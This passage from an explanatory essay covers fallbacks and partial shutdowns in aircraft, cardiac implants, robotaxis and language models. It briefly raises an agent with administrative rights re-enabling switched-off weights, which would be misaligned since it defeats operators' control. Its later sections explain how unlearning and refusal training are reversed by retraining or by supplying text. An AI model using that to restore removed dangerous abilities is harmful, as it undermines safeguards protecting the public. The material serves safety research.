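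The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. The laboratory, which helped develop the system, claims it can prevent 98 per cent of crashes in which a working aircraft flies into the ground. Weber's *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (2024) attributes 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths to these crashes. The saves are strong evidence that the fallback works in real emergencies, but they don't show how often it acted needlessly or too late.

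The US Air Force's Air Combat Command reports that test flights up to 2010 included 1,670 automatic pull-ups without a failure. If the tests were representative, a failure rate above about 1 in 560 is unlikely, but there were far too few tests to show a rate as low as one in a billion.

The designers ranked doing no harm first, staying out of the pilot's way second and preventing collisions third. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* likewise ranks preventing nuisance warnings above recovering the aircraft. This order makes sense because fighter pilots fly low on purpose. They would soon bypass a system that spoiled their attack runs, as plant operators do with over-sensitive shutdowns.

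A recovery region protects only against the dangers its designers included. Auto GCAS, for example, deals only with collisions with the ground. The same developers built a separate system for collisions between aircraft, and then one that combines the two.

The same method can supervise neural networks. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) allowed the fallback to be unverified too. They replaced the advance proof of the fallback with checks during operation, and proved the overall architecture safe. In one case study, neural networks flew groups of F-16s without collisions even though the networks occasionally gave unsafe commands. The method still needs a check that engineers can trust, which is possible for aircraft because it can use their positions and speeds.

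Learned controllers have since been used on crewed aircraft. Army Recognition covered Lockheed Martin's announcement in February 2026 that an AI agent, trained in simulation, had flown missile-evasion manoeuvres aboard the X-62A test jet. The flight is evidence of the AI's flying ability, but it doesn't establish how well a fallback would recover the jet if the AI failed.

### The magnet and the defibrillator

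Implanted defibrillators show that a device can lose a dangerous function and keep a vital one. They detect dangerously fast heart rhythms and stop them with rapid pacing or a shock. Most can also act as pacemakers, which send small pulses to a heart that beats too slowly. During surgery, the device can mistake interference from an electric cutting tool for a deadly rhythm and may deliver a shock the patient doesn't need.

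A magnet placed on the skin over most implanted defibrillators suspends their shocks. *Perioperative Management of Patients with Cardiac Implantable Electronic Devices* explains that this turns off the treatment of fast rhythms without affecting the pacing for slow ones. The clinician doesn't have to reprogram anything, and removing the magnet normally restores the shocks. This partial shutdown works because the manufacturers separated the two functions in advance. However, the device won't treat a deadly fast rhythm while the magnet is in place.

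Even this simple way of stopping shocks does not always work. Kreimer, Korthals and colleagues (2025), in *When the All-Purpose Tool Fails*, connected 15 defibrillators from five manufacturers to a heart simulator and applied a magnet just after a clinician's programmer had finished communicating with each device. The eight from Abbott, Boston Scientific, Medtronic and Microport responded at once. The seven from Biotronik did not respond for five to seven minutes and kept delivering shocks. They also turned shocks back on after eight hours under the magnet. A surgeon could assume during the initial delay that the shocks were off, and a dying patient whose family had chosen to have no more shocks could receive one overnight. The bench test covered only a few models, but it used the standard magnets that clinicians use.

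A magnet's effect also depends on the device's settings. Clinicians can program some devices to ignore magnets. *Interference by Modern Smartphones and Accessories with Cardiac Pacemakers and Defibrillators* reports that an optional setting on certain Boston Scientific models leaves the shocks off even after the magnet is removed. Staff who rely on the magnet need to know which device a patient has and how it is programmed.

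### A pacemaker fallback that could stop pacing

Boston Scientific's pacemakers also have a fallback called Safety Mode. Boston Scientific (2026) describes it as separate, minimal hardware that continues basic pacing if the processor, program or memory fails. Three resets within about 48 hours trigger a permanent switch to Safety Mode, and the patient then needs a new device.

The design resembles Simplex, but a battery defect exposed weaknesses in the design. Boston Scientific (2024) warned doctors about roughly 13 per cent of its ACCOLADE family of pacemakers, all built before September 2018. Their batteries could develop high internal resistance, so the voltage dipped when the device used extra power, typically to communicate with a clinician's equipment. Each dip could cause a reset, and three resets could trigger Safety Mode even though the processor was working properly. About 70 per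 cent of the switches to Safety Mode happened during check-ups in a clinic.

Safety Mode's settings are fixed, so doctors can't adjust them to the patient. It is ten times as sensitive to electrical signals as the normal setting for a slow heartbeat. It also measures those signals between the tip of the wire in the heart and the pacemaker's case, which picks up more activity from other muscles. In some patients, the device may therefore register a twitching chest muscle as a heartbeat and hold back its own pulse. Boston Scientific says it couldn't use a narrower measurement because Safety Mode has to work for every patient, and not all of them have the wire for it.

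A patient whose heart can beat unaided may get through such a pause, but one who depends on the pacemaker may faint or die. In Simplex terms, that patient may have no recovery region, because the fallback can't be relied on from any starting state. The fallback also shares a battery with the system it replaces, and its stronger pulses drain that battery faster.

The FDA's *Pacemaker Correction* lists four deaths and 2,557 serious injuries that Boston Scientific had reported in connection with the issue by March 18, 2026. The FDA's earlier notice, *Pacemaker Recall*, listed two deaths and 832 injuries. The recalls also grew, from about 203,000 devices, according to what the company told MedTech Dive, to more than a million, according to Cardiovascular Business' *FDA details Class I recalls for more than 1 million pacemakers*. Most of those pacemakers never entered Safety Mode, so dividing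 the deaths by a million would badly understate the danger to a patient who depends on pacing and whose device did enter it.

*Safety of a pacemaker mode intended to protect patients* (Hauser, Kapphahn-Bergs and colleagues, 2025) compared the fallbacks of four manufacturers in the FDA's database of adverse events. Of 574 major events between 2021 and 2024, 525 involved Boston Scientific's Safety Mode, 31 involved Abbott's fallback, 18 Medtronic's and none Biotronik's. These counts don't measure how dangerous each fallback is once it starts, because the battery defect put many more Boston Scientific devices into Safety Mode. But reports described withheld pacing in 204 of the 349 fainting episodes in Safety Mode, while the reports on Abbott's and Medtronic's fallbacks described none. This difference points to the sensitivity setting, as Hauser and colleagues conclude, and suggests that a simple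 fallback needn't have this flaw.

A pacemaker still needs a fallback, because Safety Mode may be all that keeps a dependent patient alive if the processor fails. It is better to prevent needless switches into that mode than to remove it. Boston Scientific's software update of August 2025 turned off the pacemaker's long-range radio when the battery deteriorated past a threshold. This is graceful degradation, since the patient loses remote monitoring before pacing is at risk. According to the FDA, the update didn't turn the radio off in every situation, and a nearby magnet could cause it to turn the radio off unnecessarily. A second update in March 2026 corrected both faults, though some dependent patients' pacemakers may still enter Safety Mode during check-ups.

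### Where the method runs out

The hospital's ventilation would suit Simplex well. Suppose the pressure in an isolation room must stay at least 2.5 pascals below the corridor's, so that air flows inwards. The agent's worst settings could reduce the difference by 0.1 pascal per second, and the monitor checks it every second. The fallback is an extraction fan that always runs at full speed and needs five seconds to take effect. Including the second between checks, the difference could fall for six seconds, so the fan must take over at 2.5 + 0.1 × 6 = 3.1 pascals. These figures are invented, but engineers could measure the real ones.

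Such a fallback would also make it reasonable for the hospital to act on weaker warnings. If it cut the cost of a full shutdown to a tenth, the threshold for using an off switch in the earlier cost example would drop from a 1 in 100 probability of harm to 1 in 1,000.

When an agent summarizes a patient's history for another hospital, there is no safety measurement comparable to the distance to an obstacle or the pressure difference between a room and the corridor. There is also no agreed way to define when a correspondence can still be corrected, and the effect of a message depends on how people respond to it. Sending a confidential record can cause irreversible harm immediately, while bad advice may cause harm over weeks through messages that are each reasonable on their own.

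The summary also lacks a verified fallback. The slow sorting program can sort any list that the fast one can, but no simple, proven program can summarize any medical history. A smaller or older language model would have fewer parts, but nobody has verified it either, and it may share the faults of the model it replaces. Checking during operation, as in Black-Box Simplex, doesn't solve the problem if the checker is another language model with its own error rate. The remaining options are to stop and wait, or to give the work to a person, such as the pharmacist with the telephone.

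A simple program can also handle some parts of a single task but not others. Sha describes a pump that lets patients give themselves morphine after surgery by pressing a button. The pump must stay safe no matter how they press it. A hospital could similarly put a simple program between the agent and the pharmacy to reject any order above a maximum dose. The program would enforce that limit whatever the agent ordered, but it couldn't tell whether the patient needed the drug.

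## What happened when driverless cars stopped in the road?

A single robotaxi can generally stop safely in or beside the road. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, robotaxis run by Waymo, a sister company of Google, came to a halt nearly 1,600 times. Some blocked fire crews and an ambulance.

### When is a stopped car in a safe state?

The engineering body SAE International defines the levels of driving automation in its standard J3016, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). The standard defines the minimal risk condition as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip can't or shouldn't continue. A level 3 car drives itself, but a person must be ready to take over and bring it to that condition. A level 4 car, such as a robotaxi, must be able to reach it without a person's help.

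The standard allows the car to stop in its current path, pull out of traffic or drive back to its depot, depending on the fault and the surroundings. For example, in Connected Automated Driving's *Minimal risk condition*, a motorway car with a minor sensor fault might pull onto the hard shoulder, and a slow urban shuttle with a damaged forward sensor might stop at once. So a stop in a traffic lane can satisfy the definition. But the definition mentions only the risk of a crash, and a car blocking a fire station's exit may be unlikely to crash. The definition also applies to trips that have to end. A car waiting for advice is meant to continue its trip, so it is unclear whether it has reached a minimal risk condition.

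Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, argues in a post for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (Stanford CIS, 2022) that the definition makes level 4 almost meaningless. He points out that if the minimal risk condition is whatever state a car can manage at the time, any car that can stop will always achieve it. A car that could only stop in its lane would then count as level 4, although such a car has long been the textbook example of level 3.

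Smith would distinguish the state a car can reach from the state people should expect it to reach. What people should expect depends on the road and the rest of the vehicle, but not on the limits of the driving system. If a driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic, no driver could reach the shoulder, so people should expect only a stop in the lane. If the car hits a deer and loses its sensors, stopping in the lane may again be the best it can do. But people should still expect it to reach the shoulder, because the road and the wheels would allow it, so the driving system has failed.

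Smith's minimum standard is that a car must stop outside the active lanes unless the road or some part of the vehicle other than the driving system prevents it. He concedes that the line between the driving system and the rest of the vehicle can be hard to draw, since a brake actuator could belong to either. The standard would at least stop developers from using the limits of their own design to excuse a blocked lane.

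### San Francisco on 20 December 2025

A substation fire cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the utility PG&E's customers there, according to Fortune. Traffic signals went dark across the city. Waymo had programmed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers halt and take turns. A car could also send a request for remote staff to confirm that it should go. These staff advise the car but don't steer it.

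*Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), Waymo's own account, reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day. But the outage also caused a spike in the cars' requests for confirmation, which led to a backlog. Cars waiting for answers added to the congestion.

*San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reported that city officials later cited Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stops of at least two minutes. The number of cars that stopped was probably smaller, because one car can stop several times and Fortune put Waymo's fleet in the city in the hundreds, but some accounts turned the figure into more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis. There was about one long stop for every four or five dark traffic signals the cars crossed, though some of the stopped cars may have been stuck in traffic.

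*Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (Mass Transit, 2026) reports that Waymo told the San Francisco Chronicle at 4 p.m. that it was still serving the city. At 5:46 p.m. the mayor texted Waymo's chief executive that one of its cars was keeping a fire engine from reaching a fire. Waymo did not pause the service until 6 p.m. At 8:24 p.m. the chief executive wrote that every car had pulled over or was heading back to base.

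The pause stopped new rides but didn't clear the streets. Waymo told the cars to park and brought them back to the depots in waves, which kept them from all entering traffic at once. The service resumed on Sunday afternoon.

SFCTA's *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market* (2026), the county transportation authority's account of a city hearing in March, records at least 63 cars that people had to retrieve by hand. It also reports that stalled Waymos delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them the substation fire itself. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) quotes a Waymo representative who told a regulatory conference in January that the company's cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances". The hearing confirmed at least three. Even a few obstructions can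 be serious, since a 40-minute delay could kill a patient. Phoning the company didn't reliably help either. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) describes a 911 dispatcher who spent 53 minutes on hold with Waymo's hotline for first responders.

### Why the cars waited so long

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that the cars' software didn't appear to have failed. He called the incident an "operational management failure" because Waymo couldn't help so many cars at once, and he thought it should have suspended service as soon as the trouble began. Waymo put more emphasis on the confirmation rule, which it had adopted out of caution when its fleet was smaller. It then updated its software to give cars information about regional outages so that they cross dark junctions more decisively.

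The two explanations are compatible. Suppose, for illustration, that 800 cars are driving in the affected area. Each reaches a dark signal every two minutes and asks for confirmation at one signal in four, or once every eight minutes. If all the cars kept moving, they would send 100 requests a minute. If 20 remote staff each take one minute per answer, they can answer 20 requests a minute, which is as many as 160 moving cars would send. The other 640 cars end up waiting, for an average of 640/20 = 32 minutes. On an ordinary day, when each car might ask once every two hours, the same staff would receive fewer than seven requests a minute and answer nearly all of them immediately.

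| | Cars stopped for an answer | Average time stopped |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 640 | 32 minutes |
| Twice as many staff | 480 | 12 minutes |
| Half the cars sent home | 240 | 12 minutes |
| Cars ask at one signal in 40 | about 10 | about 1 minute |

In this example, changing the rule helps far more than doubling the staff. But it also means cars cross some junctions that a person would previously have checked, so it is an improvement only if those checks rarely caught a mistake. Sending cars home early also helps, which supports Koopman's view, though it takes rides away from people on an evening when some trains aren't running either.

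The order in which staff answer stopped cars also matters. Smith notes in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that some robotaxis were blocking others. Answering the car at the back of a queue achieves nothing until the one in front moves. Waymo told the March hearing that it had since created a form of triage, but it declined to say how long its cars had blocked traffic or when it would expand its capacity to respond. KQED reports that Waymo has 70 remote staff for about 3,000 vehicles nationwide.

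More staff would not help if the cars couldn't contact them. Smith says a power cut could also take down wireless communications, and Koopman asks what would happen in an earthquake. In Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, says she wants federal rules that require backup remote operations. A car that could pull over before requesting help would depend less on remote staff and wireless communications. By Smith's standard, cars that stopped in a junction had failed if they had a clear path to the kerb, but not if they were hemmed in by traffic.

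California's two robotaxi regulators, the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) and the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), both looked into the outage, but neither is known to have published a final finding. In an August 2026 letter, the CPUC (2026) noted that Waymo had added information about rider safety during disruptions, after a request from the commission's staff. The state has also adopted new rules that require companies to answer first responders' calls within 30 seconds and let local emergency officials order robotaxis out of an area, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. Such an order won't help if the cars can't move. The DMV can also limit a company's fleet size or where it operates, which amounts to a partial shutdown.

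### Wuhan and the Fourth of July

On 31 March 2026, at least 100 robotaxis run by Apollo Go, a service of the Chinese company Baidu, stopped on the roads of Wuhan. Reuters (2026) reported the next day that police attributed this to a "system failure", while the cause was still under investigation. Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026) reported no injuries. Some passengers were stranded in the middle lane of an elevated ring road, with traffic passing on both sides, and were afraid to get out, according to The Republic.

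In San Francisco the cars worked but the traffic signals failed, while in Wuhan the fault seems to have been in Baidu's own system. In both cities, one cause affected many cars at once, as in the common-cause failures of industrial sensors. A company that staffs its rescue crews for separate breakdowns will have too few people when many cars stop at once.

Waymo cars got stuck again on 4 July 2026, when crowds and closed roads trapped about a dozen of them after San Francisco's fireworks. Some stood for so long that their batteries ran out, and tow trucks had to remove several, according to SlashGear's *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars* (2026). The December update dealt with dark traffic signals, so there is no reason to expect it to have helped here. A stopped electric car can also get harder to move with time, because it can't drive itself out of the way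 once its battery runs out.

### When pulling over is the dangerous choice

A rule that every stranded car must leave the lane would have prevented some of these blockages, but it could also endanger people, as a collision in San Francisco on 2 October 2023 showed. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi braked, struck her and stopped. It then started to pull over with the woman underneath and dragged her about 20 feet.

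Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate, and the firm published its report in January 2024 with a technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent. Exponent found that the driving system had wrongly classified the collision as a side impact. The car therefore pulled over to reach a minimal risk condition when it should have stayed where it was. Cyprus Mail reports that regulators withdrew Cruise's permit and that the company eventually ceased operations.

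Smith's standard correctly rules out moving in this case, because the surroundings include a person under the car. But the car didn't recognise that she was there. A rule that relies on a car's perception of its surroundings is least dependable just after a collision, when that perception is most likely to be wrong.

Suppose dragging a person does 10,000 times as much harm as blocking a lane for a few minutes. The car should then pull over only if the chance that someone is underneath is below 1 in 10,000. The chance is usually that low when the car has stopped at a traffic light that is out and has hit nothing, but it is far too high just after the car has hit a pedestrian. The threshold rises if the car is blocking an ambulance, but even a hundredfold increase, to 1 in 100, wouldn't justify moving right after hitting someone.

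A person looking through the car's cameras might be able to tell whether it is safe to move, which is a good reason to have remote staff. Cruise's car moved before anyone had checked, and many of Waymo's cars stood still waiting for a check. Remote confirmation therefore makes most sense after a collision, and much less at every dark signal in a city, where the danger of moving is small and hundreds of cars need an answer at once.

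### Stopping many agents at once

Andrew Critch and David Krueger observe in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* (2020) that shutting down an AI system safely usually requires handing control to people or to another system. When many agents are running, it may be safe for one to stop but unsafe for all of them to stop at once. If only some stop, the agents left running may be unsafe without them.

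San Francisco is an example of the first difficulty. One car can wait for a remote adviser without much trouble, but 20 advisers can't handle requests from 640 cars at once. Kerb space also limits how many cars can pull over, since 800 cars at six metres each would need nearly five kilometres. A verified fallback controller doesn't remove this problem if its proof covers one vehicle and assumes the others keep moving. The operator has to plan for the whole fleet, for example by stopping cars in waves or never running more than it can rescue.

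The second difficulty arises when agents rely on one another. Suppose the hospital uses one agent to order drugs and another to check the orders for dangerous combinations. If the staff shut down the checking agent because of a fault, the ordering agent will keep placing orders that nobody checks. The staff would have to pause the ordering as well or ask the pharmacist to check each order. One pharmacist could probably check the orders for a single ward, but if every ward lost its checking agent on the same morning, the orders would pile up as the robotaxis' requests did.

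## Can a dangerous ability be removed from a model and the rest kept?

The hospital can stop its checking agent and leave its ordering agent running because they are separate programs. A language model's abilities aren't separated this way. The same model may explain to a nurse how a vaccine works and tell someone else how to make a virus spread more easily. Its developer would like to delete the second ability and keep the first, which would be a partial shutdown inside the model. This matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, because the developer can't switch off other people's copies.

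### Why there is no part to unplug

A language model consists of millions or billions of numbers, called weights. During training, the model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a large collection of text. After each batch of text, a program adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct tokens more likely. Any passage can change any weight. A page about viruses changes many of the same weights as a page about cooking, and nobody chooses or records where the knowledge is stored.

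The weights behind a dangerous ability are difficult to find after a model has been trained. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) cites work in which researchers cut a concept out of a trained model, but the model relearned it very quickly with further training. The researchers may not have found all the right weights. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) notes that different kinds of knowledge also overlap in a model's internal signals, so trying to damage one kind can damage another.

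Developers usually train the model to refuse dangerous requests instead of removing the ability, which changes its answers but leaves the knowledge in place. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, relays the argument that such training often puts a "wrapper" around abilities that are still there. Further training can undo the refusals and make those abilities usable again.

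### Unlearning after training

Unlearning changes a trained model so that it loses chosen knowledge or abilities and keeps the others. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method called representation misdirection for unlearning, or RMU, with which later methods are often compared. It also introduced WMDP, a test of dangerous knowledge with 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, computer security and chemistry. Experts wrote the questions about topics close to the dangerous ones, so that publishing the test wouldn't help anyone build a weapon. Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25 per cent on average.

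RMU needs a collection of forbidden text, such as papers on dangerous viruses, and a collection of ordinary text, for which Li and colleagues used Wikipedia articles. It keeps a frozen copy of the original model and adjusts the weights of another copy to make L as small as possible:

L = L_forget + α · L_retain

L_forget = average of ‖h(t) − c·u‖² over the tokens t of the forbidden text

L_retain = average of ‖h(t) − h₀(t)‖² over the tokens t of the ordinary text

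h(t) is the list of numbers, called activations, that one chosen layer of the adjusted model produces for token t, and h₀(t) is the frozen copy's list for the same token. The direction u is random and stays fixed, and c sets how far the activations are pushed along it. The first term pushes the activations on forbidden text towards a large, meaningless value that later layers can't use. The second term penalizes any change on ordinary text, and α sets the balance between the two terms. Only three layers of the model change.

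Li and colleagues tried this on three models, the smallest with about 7 billion weights. They measured general knowledge with MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects. The table gives the percentage of correct answers before and after unlearning. Its last two columns are subjects within MMLU.

| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP computer security | All of MMLU | Virology | Computer security |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
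| Zephyr-7B | 63.7 → 31.2 | 44.0 → 28.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 | 52.4 → 25.9 | 65.0 → 45.0 |
| Yi-34B | 75.3 → 30.7 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 72.6 → 70.6 | 57.2 → 22.3 | 84.0 → 46.0 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8 → 34.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 | 68.2 → 67.1 | 50.0 → 34.3 | 80.0 → 58.0 |

Scores for dangerous abilities fall most of the way to the level of guessing, while the general score hardly changes. But the general score is an average, so it can hide large losses in individual subjects. If 57 subjects count equally and a model loses 25 points in two of them, its average drops by less than one point. In two of the three models, scores in introductory virology fell roughly to the level of guessing, a loss a hospital would notice long before it noticed a change in the general score.

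The removal is also shallow, because further training can reverse it. When Li and colleagues trained an unlearned model on the forbidden security text, its score recovered. Without retraining, they could recover little of the knowledge by examining the activations, and an automated search for wordings that would unlock it failed on the two questions they tried. They considered retraining outside their scope, because a company that keeps its model on its own servers controls all further training and can apply unlearning last. This is reasonable for such a company, but it doesn't help with a model that people can download.

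Further training can undo a safeguard even when nobody intends it to. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested circuit breaking, a related method that also scrambles a model's activations on dangerous text. It quickly stopped working after they trained the model on ordinary Wikipedia articles. A hospital that trained a model on its own paperwork might therefore restore a dangerous ability without knowing it. A partial shutdown should leave nothing running that can bring back the stopped part, and these methods don't meet that condition once someone retrains the model.

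The evidence also comes mostly from small, old models. *UnlearningSoup* (2026) still runs its WMDP tests on Zephyr-7B, a model from 2023.

### Leaving the knowledge out of the training data

A developer can instead remove the dangerous text before training, so that the model never learns it. O'Brien and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on all of their data and some on filtered versions. They listed terms from papers on biological threats and flagged every document that contained at least two of them. Their strong filter discarded every flagged document, about 8 per cent of all documents in the main phase of training and 9 per cent in the final phase. In the final phase, a weaker version used a classifier to review the flagged documents and discarded about 5 per cent of all documents.

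O'Brien and colleagues also found a flaw in WMDP. Always picking the longest answer gets 46 per cent of the biology questions right, so a good score may partly reflect test-taking tricks rather than knowledge. They therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and built a harder version in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others. The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder version. They scored above chance on the multiple-choice version, where circuit breaking suppressed the knowledge more than filtering did. The researchers saw no loss in general abilities unrelated to biology.

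Filtering's main advantage was that it made the knowledge hard to put back. The filtered models substantially resisted relearning it through 10,000 steps of further training on 305 million tokens of biothreat-related text, more than ten times as much as the best safeguards added after training could withstand. But O'Brien and colleagues admit that this isn't much training in absolute terms, since each attempt took about 17 hours on two processors. They think the text would be harder to obtain than the computing power. Even WMDP, a fairly harmless substitute for real weapons knowledge, cost more than $200,000 to produce.

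They also tried to strengthen the filter by training the model on false biology, but this often raised the model's score, perhaps because the false documents taught it enough biological vocabulary to guess better. Active suppression has worked better. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, filtered medical text out of the training data and also interleaved ordinary training with steps that made the model worse at predicting such text. A model of 1 billion weights trained this way needed more than 20 times as much medical text to match an unfiltered model's predictions as one trained with filtering alone. If that holds for larger models, developers can improve considerably on filtering alone. So far the result covers only predicting medical papers, which is very different from carrying out a dangerous task.

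Filters also discard useful text. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, put the precision of O'Brien and colleagues' filter at 44 per cent, so more than half of what it removes is harmless. A looser filter would keep more of that text but let more dangerous material through.

A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it. When O'Brien and colleagues put the relevant scientific abstract before the question, the filtered models answered well. Adding circuit breaking to the filter largely prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood both further training and supplied text. An agent with web search may find such text by itself. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person could run the same search, so the model may add little, though it could still help by explaining what it found.

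### Weights that can be switched off

Cloud and colleagues instead decided in advance where the model would store the dangerous knowledge. Training adjusts each weight using a gradient, which measures how a small change in that weight would affect the error. Their method, gradient routing, blocks some of these gradients depending on the text. On a passage about viruses, for example, it updates only a reserved group of weights. After training, the developer deletes that group.

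The labels don't have to be perfect, because knowledge about a topic such as viruses tends to gather in the reserved part of the model even when some passages about it are unlabelled. Cloud and colleagues trained a 303-million-weight model in which the word "California" could update only one position in the model's internal signal. Afterwards, "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento" were also closely associated with that position, although the researchers had not routed them there. They call this absorption. Once the reserved part helps to predict related text, less error remains for the other weights to correct, so those weights learn less about the topic.

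They then tried to remove virology from a model of 0.7 billion weights by routing 20 words, among them "virus", "DNA" and "vaccine". They reported the model's loss, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gives to the correct next token. Deleting the reserved part raised the loss on dangerous biology text from 2.60 to 4.28. It raised the loss on general text even more, from 2.93 to 4.86, a roughly sevenfold fall in the typical probability of a correct token. The model needed 32 steps of repair training before it worked properly again. After the repair and a short retraining on two virology documents, the removal was selective but modest, with the typical probability 3 per cent lower than at the start on general text and 17 per cent lower on the dangerous text.

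Shilov and colleagues changed the method so that the model can work without the reserved part from the start. In their version, selective gradient masking, text clearly about the forbidden topic updates only the reserved weights. For some of the text clearly about other topics, the program sets the reserved weights to zero while the model makes its predictions, so the rest of the model learns to work without them. All other text trains the whole model as usual. Setting the reserved weights to zero after training removes the topic.

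They tested this by removing biology from a model of 254 million weights trained on Wikipedia. Removal reduced general performance about as much as cutting the computing used for training by 5 or 6 per cent. They then retrained this model, and models that had gone through RMU or filtering, on a mixture that was half biology until each predicted biology text as well as an unfiltered model. Wikipedia's biology articles made up 3.7 per cent of the 3.7 billion training tokens, or about 137 million, so the amount of retraining each model needed can also be expressed as a share of that figure.

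| How biology was removed | Biology tokens needed to restore it | Share of the original 137 million |
|---|---|---|
| RMU after training | 13 million | 9% |
| Filtering out biology | 85 million | 62% |
| Filtering out biology, medicine, chemistry and environment | 92 million | 67% |
| Selective gradient masking | 92 million | 67% |

The model treated with RMU needed less than a tenth of the original text, which suggests that it still had most of the knowledge. The other three needed well over half, so they seem to have been learning much of the subject again.

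Masking is no harder to reverse than the stricter filter, but it works better with bad labels. In another experiment, Shilov and colleagues trained a 64-million-weight model on children's stories in English and Spanish and tried to remove the Spanish. They left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After removal, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model that had seen fewer than a million tokens of it. A filter that missed the same fifth would have let all 144 million through. The leakage shrank as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights, which is encouraging, but commercial models are far larger. Even the 254-million-weight model was too small to give a meaningful WMDP score, so its results don't show whether masking removes a dangerous ability or only makes biology text harder to predict.

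### Knowledge with two uses

All three methods require someone to separate dangerous knowledge from useful knowledge, which may not be possible in computer security. A defender has to understand how an attacker would exploit a flaw in order to repair it. Li and colleagues accept that most security knowledge is useful for both attack and defence, and the fall in Yi-34B's computer security score from 84 to 46 shows what a defender could lose. They consider biology more promising because some of it, such as the history of weapons programmes, is of little use to doctors. They didn't try to unlearn chemistry because they weren't sure the benefit would outweigh the damage to the model.

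The same problem arises in harmless subjects. When Li and colleagues made Zephyr-7B unlearn international and professional law, its score on jurisprudence, which they had meant to keep, fell from 71.3 to 37.0. Better methods may reduce such damage without eliminating it. Selective gradient masking, for example, removed more biology than the stricter filter did and preserved more medicine and chemistry. But Cloud and colleagues concede that if two abilities depend on the same knowledge, removing one may necessarily harm the other.

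One option, suggested by Li and colleagues, is to give approved users, such as virologists, the original model and everyone else a version with the dangerous ability removed. Selective gradient masking can produce both versions from one training run. The company would have to check who its users are, which Anthropic had no way to do in June 2026.

A capable model might also work out what its developer removed. Suppose a dangerous task depends on three missing facts, and a model can deduce each from its remaining knowledge with probability q, independently of the others. The probability that it deduces all three is q³, which is 1 in 1,000 for a weak reasoner with q = 0.1 and about one half for a strong one with q = 0.8, even though the developer removed the same facts from both. These numbers are invented, and the experiments above don't supply real ones, because they tested small models mostly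 on recalling facts or predicting text. Cloud and colleagues similarly point out that a network might learn enough from general biology to help with a weapon even if it was never trained on text about weapons. Removing general biology too would prevent that, but it would make the model useless to a hospital.

Some dangers have little to do with knowledge. The hospital's agent could leak records because it knew how to write an email, a skill it needs for its work. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts found in a small share of documents but not for tendencies such as rudeness or a willingness to help with harmful requests. Other researchers found that filtering out toxic text sometimes made models easier to manipulate.

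Routing might work better for behaviour. Cloud and colleagues trained a simple program to walk around a grid of 25 squares towards either of two targets, and routed what it learned about each target to a separate module. When the program used only the module for the desired target, it mostly avoided the other target, even if the trainers had seen which target it reached in only a small fraction of cases. But the two behaviours in this toy problem were easy to tell apart, while leaking a record and properly sending one to another hospital may involve almost identical steps.

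### Preparing for a stop

None of this would help much in the first hour of an emergency. Filtering means training the model again. O'Brien and colleagues' filter alone ran for a day and a half on 80 processors, which was less than 1 per cent of the computing that training required. RMU is much quicker, with only 150 to 500 updates to the weights, but somebody first has to collect the forbidden text, then try different settings and check what else the model has lost. In the meantime, the operator would have to block dangerous requests with a classifier or take away the agent's tools.

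If a developer has set apart certain weights in advance, an operator could switch them off almost at once. The operator could set them to zero, or keep two copies of the model running and send every request to the restricted one. The magnet that suspends a defibrillator's shocks also works because the functions were separated in advance. Shilov and colleagues tested removing an ability after training, not switching it off in a model already in use, so it is unknown how well a switch would work in practice. The first version of gradient routing would have made a poor switch, because after the removal the model barely worked until it was repaired.

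Such a switch covers only the topics the developer chose before training, so it can't turn off a dangerous ability outside them. An operator who can set the weights to zero can also restore them, and so could an agent with administrative rights over the model's files. Before releasing a downloadable model, the developer would have to delete the reserved weights, and approved users would then need a separate copy.

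A company can also keep dangerous knowledge outside the model. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that it could train a model on filtered data and give trusted users access to a database of the missing material, since filtered models can use information they are shown. Staff can rehearse disconnecting the database, which is an ordinary operation and leaves the model's weights unchanged. Disconnecting it would not remove what the model could deduce for itself or what users had already copied.

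## Can dangerous requests be blocked while the model stays in service?

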